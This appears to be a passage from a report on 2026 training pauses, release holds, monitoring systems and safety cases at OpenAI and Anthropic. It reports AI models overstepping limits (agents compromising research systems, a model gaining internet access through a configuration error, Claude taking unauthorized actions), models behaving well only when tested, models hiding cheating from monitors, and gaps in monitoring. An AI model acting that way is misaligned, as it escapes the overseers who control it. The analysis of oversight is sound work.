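The system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour, attempts to get round safeguards and similar problems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If an important security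 boundary seems to have been crossed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Running lightweight detectors on every token and compute-heavy investigators only on suspicious cases saves compute, but the investigators can't catch what the detectors miss. A target of 30 minutes for an alert, plus up to 30 minutes of checking, could also give a fast model up to an hour to continue. OpenAI therefore still depends on isolated environments to limit what the model can reach in that time.

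OpenAI later added a faster way to stop a run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must now get permission from a central service before it returns an answer. If staff or an automated monitor stop a job, the service refuses permission and the model stops within 35 seconds. The delay comes from permissions that the software has temporarily stored. The system makes a run stop sooner once the decision is made, but staff or a monitor still have to notice the problem first.

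### What monitoring costs in weeks

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors. (Inference means running the model, as in writing rollouts, and excludes updating its weights.) The effect on an RL run depends on how much of the run's compute goes on rollouts and how many of those rollouts the lab monitors:

**Extra compute = rollouts' share of the run × share of rollouts monitored × 20%**

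If rollouts take 80 per cent of the compute and the lab monitors all of them, the extra compute is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. A ten-week run would then take 11.6 weeks on the same chips at the same speed.

OpenAI has not published the share of GPU-hours that rollouts take in its own runs, so 80 per cent is only an assumption. Rollouts took about 87.5 per cent of the GPU-hours in the run for one of the two smaller Olmo models mentioned earlier and 50 per cent in the other, which gives some idea of the range.

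| Rollouts' share of the run | Share of rollouts monitored | Extra compute | Length of a ten-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | All | 17.5% | 11.8 weeks |
| 80% | All | 16% | 11.6 weeks |
| 80% | Half | 8% | 10.8 weeks |
| 50% | All | 10% | 11.0 weeks |

Monitoring only half of the rollouts would be realistic if half the work in a run involved no tools, since OpenAI's general requirement covers work with tools. The 20 per cent compute overhead is also an average, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Outsiders therefore can't use the figure to calculate how much monitoring slows OpenAI as a whole.

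A lab that can't wait the extra 1.6 weeks could add 16 per cent more chips, if it has them and the run can use them efficiently. Otherwise it could stop after ten weeks, with only as much RL done as an unmonitored run would complete in 8.6 weeks. In the previous section's example, the model would then reach 57.3 per cent instead of 58.6. The lab would lose about two-thirds of the 1.9 points it hoped to gain by extending the run from eight weeks to ten because of monitoring.

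The estimate covers only compute, not the time lost to pauses. That time is harder to plan for, because a false alarm may take minutes to dismiss while a real security fault may stop a run for weeks. OpenAI also moved its riskier work into more secure environments, and said that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering and caused great cost and delay. Much of that was probably one-off, whereas monitoring uses compute in every run.

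### Safety cases for training runs

Monitoring helps a lab notice a problem during a run, whereas a safety case is meant to show beforehand that the run is safe enough to start or continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them, and the idea of applying them to AI training predates OpenAI's proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

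On 28 September 2026, after a second pause in training its most capable models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Read literally, that would apply even to a two-week extension. Besides showing that scores were still rising, the team asking for more time would have to show that its safeguards were still adequate for a stronger model.

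OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. A summary by the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documents should cover and how the company would approve them:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
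2. Another member of the team writes a dissent, looking for gaps in the argument and giving a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

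Some of the evidence has to come from the run itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the company's own isolated environments and find weaknesses. It also recommends tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested, because a model that does might behave well only during tests. Either result could change as training continues. For example, a checkpoint from week 8 might fail to escape an environment that the week-10 checkpoint could escape.

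Another recommendation is to keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. If graders penalized a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, which would make the cheating harder for monitors to detect. OpenAI now tests how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before release.

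A safety case can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. On 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed its frontier RL training, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A safety case that relied on those systems to contain a model would need to be reviewed. OpenAI had also cut off internet access for frontier training. This removes one way for a model to escape, however capable it is, but can't protect against every weakness inside the company's network.

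The main weakness of these guidelines is that OpenAI's own staff write, criticize and approve the case. The vetoes help only if a senior leader is willing to stop a run that the company wants to finish. OpenAI says that auditors should have enough access to check the claims, and Apollo's project could provide some of that checking. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would still not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at bad behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Otherwise a run could look safe because containment was working, while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

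The guidelines cover only RL training, so a lab would still need separate tests before internal use and general release. Some of the evidence could inform both training and release decisions. A team that had tested every second checkpoint for its safety case would already know a lot about the release candidate, and might find unexpected changes before the last three weeks.

By December, OpenAI was proposing something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company suggests that labs should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. It would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity does not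 capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL produces many of those gains, so a lab could extend an RL run and make its model much more capable without getting closer to a limit based on perplexity alone.

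## Holding, restricting or cancelling a release

After testing a model, a lab can release it to everyone, release it to selected customers, or release it widely with some abilities blocked. It can also postpone the release, or abandon that version and move on to the next. Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro after disappointing results, but OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety or security for the holds they announced in 2026.

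The right choice depends on what the testers found. If criminals could use the model to break into computers, the lab can choose its customers carefully or block that kind of request. These measures don't help much if the model itself ignores limits, because it could do so while working for an honest customer. The lab then has to retrain it, which means a delay or a cancellation. If the danger is that someone will steal the weights or that the model will escape during training, the lab has to act before it has a release candidate.

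A delay can affect several different dates. Postponing pretraining makes the base model late. If the lab pauses an RL run, it must either train the model less or finish later. Stopping internal use keeps staff from working with the model and may delay safety tests, which require running the model. Delaying general release affects only customers.

News reports sometimes confuse a delay in pretraining with a delay in release. For example, the summary of Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), published by the news site CyberScoop, described a delayed release. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, which comes months before a release.

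The table lists the main holds of 2026, roughly in the order they began.

| Decision | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos-class models | General release | February to June |
| The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customer access | At least a week in June |
| OpenAI pauses RL after the Hugging Face attack | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
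| OpenAI holds its largest RL run | Training for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses frontier work again | RL and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | No new date reported |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Start of pretraining | November to January, or later |
| Anthropic holds some newer models | General release | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |

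### Limiting who can use a model, and for what

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei gave these dates in a post on 21 October, which Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. In April there were about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*

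The hold was probably shorter than those four months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical commentary, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on 9 June. Anthropic first had such a model in February, 14 to 18 weeks earlier. Even without a hold, the invented calendar allows six weeks between the end of RL and general release. If the February model had finished its RL and Anthropic works at a similar speed, the hold added about 8 to 12 weeks.

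Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger might be hiding a shortage of chips, since serving 50 partners takes far fewer chips than serving the public. There was good evidence that the danger was real. *Claude Mythos*, in the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic had demonstrated many of the security flaws the model found and had won the cooperation of large technology and security companies, which would soon have noticed if the claims were false. But a shortage of chips could still have been a second reason to limit the release.

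Restricting access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. This works only while the lab can keep unauthorized users out and rivals stay behind. An unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of the company. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The partners with early access therefore had about two months between the April announcement and general release, and about six months before a Chinese lab nearly caught up at exploiting flaws.

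Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argued that the cautious rollout was justified, but reported that someone had apparently got round the safeguards soon after the general release in June. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. On the seventh day of the suspension, thezvi's *AI #173* put the chance of it ending by 1 July at slightly under half.

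This kind of interruption can do more damage than a slower launch, because customers may already have built products on the model. A lab that expects a government to object has a commercial reason to limit access at first. When OpenAI introduced its next family of models, GPT-5.6, only partners approved by the US government could use it, with wider access to follow, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

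OpenAI limited both who could use Astra and what they could use it for. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially limit the model to businesses, so that they could deal with weaknesses in their systems. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

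For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and in its tests with jailbreaks the model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs check for misuse that the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Other monitors check whether the model is exceeding its authority and can stop it mid-task.

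These restrictions let OpenAI release the model sooner, but OpenAI expected them to block more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended, including some work unrelated to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API stops, which is a bigger problem for a business that has built an automated service on the model. The lab can relax the restrictions later without retraining the model, so it can launch with strict safeguards before fixing every false alarm.

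### Repairing, postponing or abandoning a version

Some delays end quickly because the tests turn out well. In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to launch, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed, although rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) gives this account, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

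In the invented calendar, a serious fault found in testing at the end of week 14 delays general release from week 16 to week 20. But if the RL run has continued on a separate branch, the next version is also due at the end of week 20. The repaired model would then offer customers nothing that the newer one doesn't, so the lab might as well abandon the old version and work on the successor. However, the successor may have the same fault because it comes from the same run, in which case the lab has to postpone both.

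The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press (2026) called this a delay but reported no new date, so it is hard to tell from a cancellation. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour.

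Limiting GPT-6.1 Astra to trusted customers would not have solved that problem. A persistent model is useful because it keeps trying when its first approach fails, but it may also keep trying after reaching a limit it should respect. Monitors can catch some of this, and OpenAI had planned to use them for Astra, but it wanted its models to behave well enough that the monitors would never need to act.

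OpenAI kept releasing smaller models. Freedom Bunker dates the launch of GPT-6 Sol to 22 September, six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Terra came out in late October. According to Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the company's models run from Luna, the smallest, through Terra and Sol to Astra, and models with the same number may have similar training data. OpenAI could thus hold back the largest 6.1 model and still sell a smaller one. It would have needed to check whether the smaller model had the same fault, because similar training could have given both models the same habits.

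A lab may also keep a model for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In the risk report that described the model, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly. The decision not to release Model 2 isn't necessarily a cancellation, because the model may never have had a release date, and a large internal model can still be useful for research or to train smaller ones.

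On 30 November, Amodei announced a hold on general releases, and news outlets differed on its scope. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story on Scripps News, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak.

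The narrower description fits Anthropic's other actions better. On 9 November the company had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, though only vetted organizations got access to Mythos 5.2. If the hold covered every new frontier model, it must have begun after that date. Neither outlet reported when the hold began or which models it affected.

### Pausing training and internal use

OpenAI's first pause of the summer was an emergency measure. On 20 July it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down the service that ran isolated training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Models run code in these environments during training, so much of the RL on coding and tool use can't continue without them.

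OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters when they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. The two-week pause it announced on 18 August covered RL on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later said this "did not halt all research".

OpenAI held its largest planned RL run until 28 August. It has not said when the hold began, but if it was on 20 July, the hold lasted 39 days. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run was under way before the attack and how much work the hold interrupted.

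In mid-August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs still had to be moved to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This order made sense for safety and also protected the release date, because the lab can't ship a model until it has finished the final safety tests. Research for later versions can wait without affecting the current launch.

Anthropic also paused some training over the summer, after its own models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had given pretraining researchers similar tasks. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each team had to meet security requirements before returning to its usual work. There was no fixed end date, so managers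 could not have known when those features would be ready.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more, since it stopped staff from using the company's frontier models for their own work as well as training them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In a statement of 23 October, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September.

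### Delaying the next model

In its longest announced training delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for a future model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV.

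Labs have a practical reason to improve security before pretraining, because trained weights are worth stealing whether or not the model has been released. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and was revising its pretraining data and RL environments to improve alignment. Changing the data after pretraining would be much more expensive, because the lab would have to repeat some of the run. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

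A six-week delay to pretraining can delay the release by less than six weeks. Under the formula from *The longest training run*, with fourfold progress a year, a month of training would achieve about 17 per cent more after a six-week wait. A run that would have taken four months would take about 3.4, so the base model would be about three and a half weeks late. This estimate assumes the trend holds over such a short period. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay, so it could have improved its methods, but it gains from better chips only if they arrive by January.

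Anthropic is also testing a limit on internal use. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, staff can still use the model for safety and security research if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. Amodei wants people to have time to study each model before they use it to build the next. He hopes to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

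The 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20 per cent faster, they could do in 11.7 days what takes 14 with the previous one, so the wait sets them back 2.3 days. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set them back 10 to 15 days on the same assumption. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set them back a week and the 90-day wait would set them back 45 days.

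The size of the speed-up is uncertain. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate compares periods many months apart, and Anthropic produced several models in that time, so the gain from one new model is probably smaller.

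The 14-day rule need not delay the release of the model it applies to, because safety testing can go ahead during the wait. In the invented calendar, the last tests and launch preparation take four weeks after safety training ends, so the wait would end before launch. A 60- or 90-day wait would end several weeks after launch. Until then, customers could use the model for their own research, while the lab that made it could not use it to improve the next one.

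### Whether a pause moved a launch

Mythos is the clearest case of a lab delaying a launch for safety reasons. Anthropic restricted the model to partners and, by Amodei's account, waited for better safeguards before releasing it generally.

OpenAI has also said it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had not published an original launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training and could have contributed to the delay. The larger RL runs that OpenAI held until late August were for future versions, so holding them would not have directly delayed the first Astra.

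Even a pause that affects the current version may not change its launch date. If the pause takes up two weeks of RL time, the lab can give the model six weeks of RL instead of eight, as it would if pretraining finished late. In the earlier worked example, this would lower the model's score from 56.7 to 54.0 per cent. Customers would get a slightly weaker model on the expected day and might never learn of the pause.

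A two-week interruption after week 10 would be harder to hide, because the remaining work prepares one particular checkpoint for release. If staff can't run the model in weeks 13 and 14, they can't test it, and the lab must delay the release, shorten the tests or cut staged access. A two-week interruption can therefore affect the model's quality or its release date, depending on when it occurs.

The September pause shows that a training pause may have little effect on other products. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol two days after the pause began, according to Freedom Bunker's dates, so training for that launch would already have finished. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its October date, but Jain blamed the model's behaviour, and training had resumed on 1 October. The pause may have reduced the time available for repairs, but there is no evidence that the model would otherwise have passed.

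Anthropic's pretraining delay will not affect any release before 2027. The company can recover some time by shortening the new model's pretraining or RL. It can also keep releasing improved versions of its current models, so customers may not notice a gap even if the new base model is late.

### What the delays cost, and to whom

The labs argue that a delay of a few weeks matters because their rivals are so close. Daily Sabah reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race". He thinks leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese developers. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

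The argument is stronger for delaying a finished model than for delaying pretraining. When Anthropic held back Mythos, a better model was ready and customers couldn't buy it. Amodei wrote that this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The commercial loss also depends partly on who gets access during the hold. Anthropic could still work with its partners, which included some very large companies, but it lost the chance to sell the model to everyone else while it was furthest ahead.

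The effect of a delay also depends on what rivals do in the meantime. If two labs stop for the same six weeks, neither gains on the other, but both lose ground to everyone else. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family, according to Freedom Bunker. A delay at Anthropic meant that Google's newest models went longer without competition from a new Anthropic base model.

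Critics reply that the pauses barely affected the products the companies were selling. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It argued that the pauses had delayed only a training run that outsiders cannot see and the general release of some newer models.

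Those launches are weak evidence that delaying pretraining did Anthropic no harm. The models released in September and November had been pretrained long before, and would have been ready whether or not Anthropic started another run in November. The labs also never promised to stop releasing products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported in September that pacing, as Amodei used the word, did not mean halting training or technical progress. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing".

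But the critics are right that the delay had not yet lost Anthropic any sales. The cost will come later and depends on how much time the company can recover. Amodei's claim of a large sacrifice is therefore better supported for Mythos than for the next model.

A post quoted by Freedom Bunker makes the harsher accusation that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the failure as restraint. The company's share prospectus is some evidence against this. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, before the month in which pretraining was due to start, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a frontier base model by more than a month to protect its weights. If this was the same run, as Tech Trenches assumes, Anthropic chose the delay before the run was due to start. It could still have foreseen that the run would be late for other reasons, and outsiders can't check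 the original plan.

The share price doesn't settle the argument either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, which might suggest that investors didn't expect a costly delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. Investors who had read the prospectus also knew about the delay before the essay appeared.

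Other critics think the delays are real but too small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, even if they are higher than its competitors'. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects that he has not explained how the company would recognize that point. The same objection applies to shorter holds, because Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its progress and has not published a test of whether it should be satisfied.

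In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws instead, and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards a legal framework. Under his proposals, companies would have to assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before general release. A government agency could block any of the three if the risk to society was unacceptable. A model could therefore be delayed at each stage, and the lab would no longer be the only one deciding for how long.

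If such a rule made every US frontier lab wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, waiting would not put any of them behind the others, but they could lose ground to Chinese labs, which would not have to follow the rule. On the earlier assumption that a new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the wait would set a US lab back about 15 days per model, or roughly 4 to 8 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese labs. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days, or a quarter of a 6-month lead.

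## What labs disclose and what outsiders can infer

To check a lab's account of its timing, an outsider needs to know four things besides the release date: when pretraining ended, how long the RL run lasted, when the lab froze the checkpoint it shipped (stopped changing its weights), and when staff began using the model for real work. The outsider could then work out how the lab divided its time between training and testing. Labs rarely disclose more than one or two of these for the same model.

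### Where the dates appear

| Source | What it usually gives | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on open models, such as Olmo 3 | Length of pretraining and of the RL run | Start of internal use |
| System cards | Test results, sometimes with the date of a test | Length of the RL run, date of the freeze |
| Company posts about pauses | First and last day of the pause | Planned length of the run that stopped |
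| Share prospectuses | Events that could affect investors | Exact dates for any stage |
| Press leaks | End of pretraining, target for release | Length of the RL run, date of the freeze |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Results for one or more checkpoints | What training happened between checkpoints |

OpenAI's posts about its 2026 pauses give exact days for some pauses but not the planned length of the interrupted runs, so an outsider can't tell whether a two-week pause took up a tenth of a run or half of it.

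Leaks can fill some of the gaps in what labs disclose. Most of the timeline for Meta's Avocado came from leaks, but the model was released at least three weeks earlier than they indicated.

Executives' statements can be too vague to show when a model was trained. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet "9-12 months ago", which Willison worked out to be roughly January to April 2024. Willison noted that it would be surprising for training to have begun before April 2024, because that was the model's stated knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end. Anthropic had also released two versions under the same name, in June and October 2024. The gap between training and release was about two to five months if Amodei meant the first version, or about six to nine if he meant the second. He may also have been referring only to pretraining.

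### One delay in two documents

Anthropic described its pretraining delay twice in five weeks, first to investors and then to the public. The first description is in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus that tells investors about the business and its risks. Anthropic filed the statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Amodei described the delay again in an essay on 30 November, when the shares had been trading for 11 days.

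| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "More than a month" | At least six weeks |
| Dates | "Recently" chosen | From November to January |
| Purpose | Protecting the model's weights from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to the business | A higher standard of safety |

Tech Trenches compared the two passages and noted that the prospectus listed the delay among its risk factors, alongside a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which drew on Reuters, reported a similar warning that pauses in training could delay revenue. The article also described the delay as a pause in training, although the run had not yet started when Anthropic postponed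 it.

The two lengths are compatible because both are minimums, and a delay of at least six weeks is also a delay of at least a month. Moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of between 32 days (30 November to 1 January) and 91 days (1 November to 31 January). "At least six weeks" raises the lower limit to 42 days. By Anthropic's account, the delay is therefore between 6 and 13 weeks, or longer if the company extends it.

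The difference in purpose is harder to explain. Anthropic may have added the alignment work after October, or left it out of the prospectus because investors care more about theft. Protecting weights is an ordinary business precaution, since a thief could copy the product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing two days after it appeared and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. He also took it to mean that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, copied to the forum LessWrong a passage in which Amodei described the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier" and said Anthropic had undertaken it proactively. Anthropic had first explained the delay as security work, but by then it had begun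 to present it as an example of slowing down voluntarily.

### Did anything move?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the delay, and it decides when the security work is good enough.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its chips for post-training anyway, which would fit the same announcement. Its releases wouldn't show whether this was the case, because a lab that really had delayed pretraining would also use its free chips for post-training, and better versions of the current models would appear either way. The best evidence would be an internal schedule from before the decision, or records of what the chips were reserved for.

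Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be dangerous because an employee might expose it. That risk offers some protection, especially against an outright lie. But if a run was already likely to be late and the company then decided to use the time for security, few employees might know that the expected delay came first.

The prospectus adds legal pressure. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false statement in a registration statement if it would matter to a reasonable investor, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's banks, which included Goldman Sachs, therefore had reason to ask for evidence of the delay, though it is not publicly known whether they asked to see a training schedule.

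The SEC's role is more limited. The front page of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may still ask a company, before the sale, to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, and that lawyers look for signs of such requests by comparing the confidential drafts with the public filing. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June and amended it confidentially five times. The date of the first draft to mention the delay would be the latest possible date for the decision, but the draft would not show the original start date.

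Liability makes it likely that Anthropic did choose to delay something, and Tech Trenches, which is otherwise hostile to the company, accepts this too. Liability is much weaker evidence of how long the delay lasted or what it cost. "More than a month" would be true of a 32-day delay. Companies also have more to fear from hiding a risk than from exaggerating one, so they tend to list everything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that risks took up nearly a third of the 335-page filing. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that such sprawling lists are common.

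Investors could also sue over a false statement in the essay under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, because the shares were already trading. They would have to prove that Anthropic knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is much harder.

### The changing figures in OpenAI's Astra post

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different benchmark figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report, compared copies of the page from an internet archive. OpenAI told the magazine that it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmarks.

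The figures below are percentages. The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains very difficult mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests hacking skills.

| Test and model | First version | Later on 3 September | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
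| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5, under review |

Some changes favoured Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6 to 58.1 per cent, and the score for its Opus 5 rose from 54.5 to 56.4 per cent.

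OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the test run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the model available to customers performs. It was considering restoring the old ExploitBench figure because the new one came from a reasoning setting that customers couldn't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that checkpoints, settings and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score.

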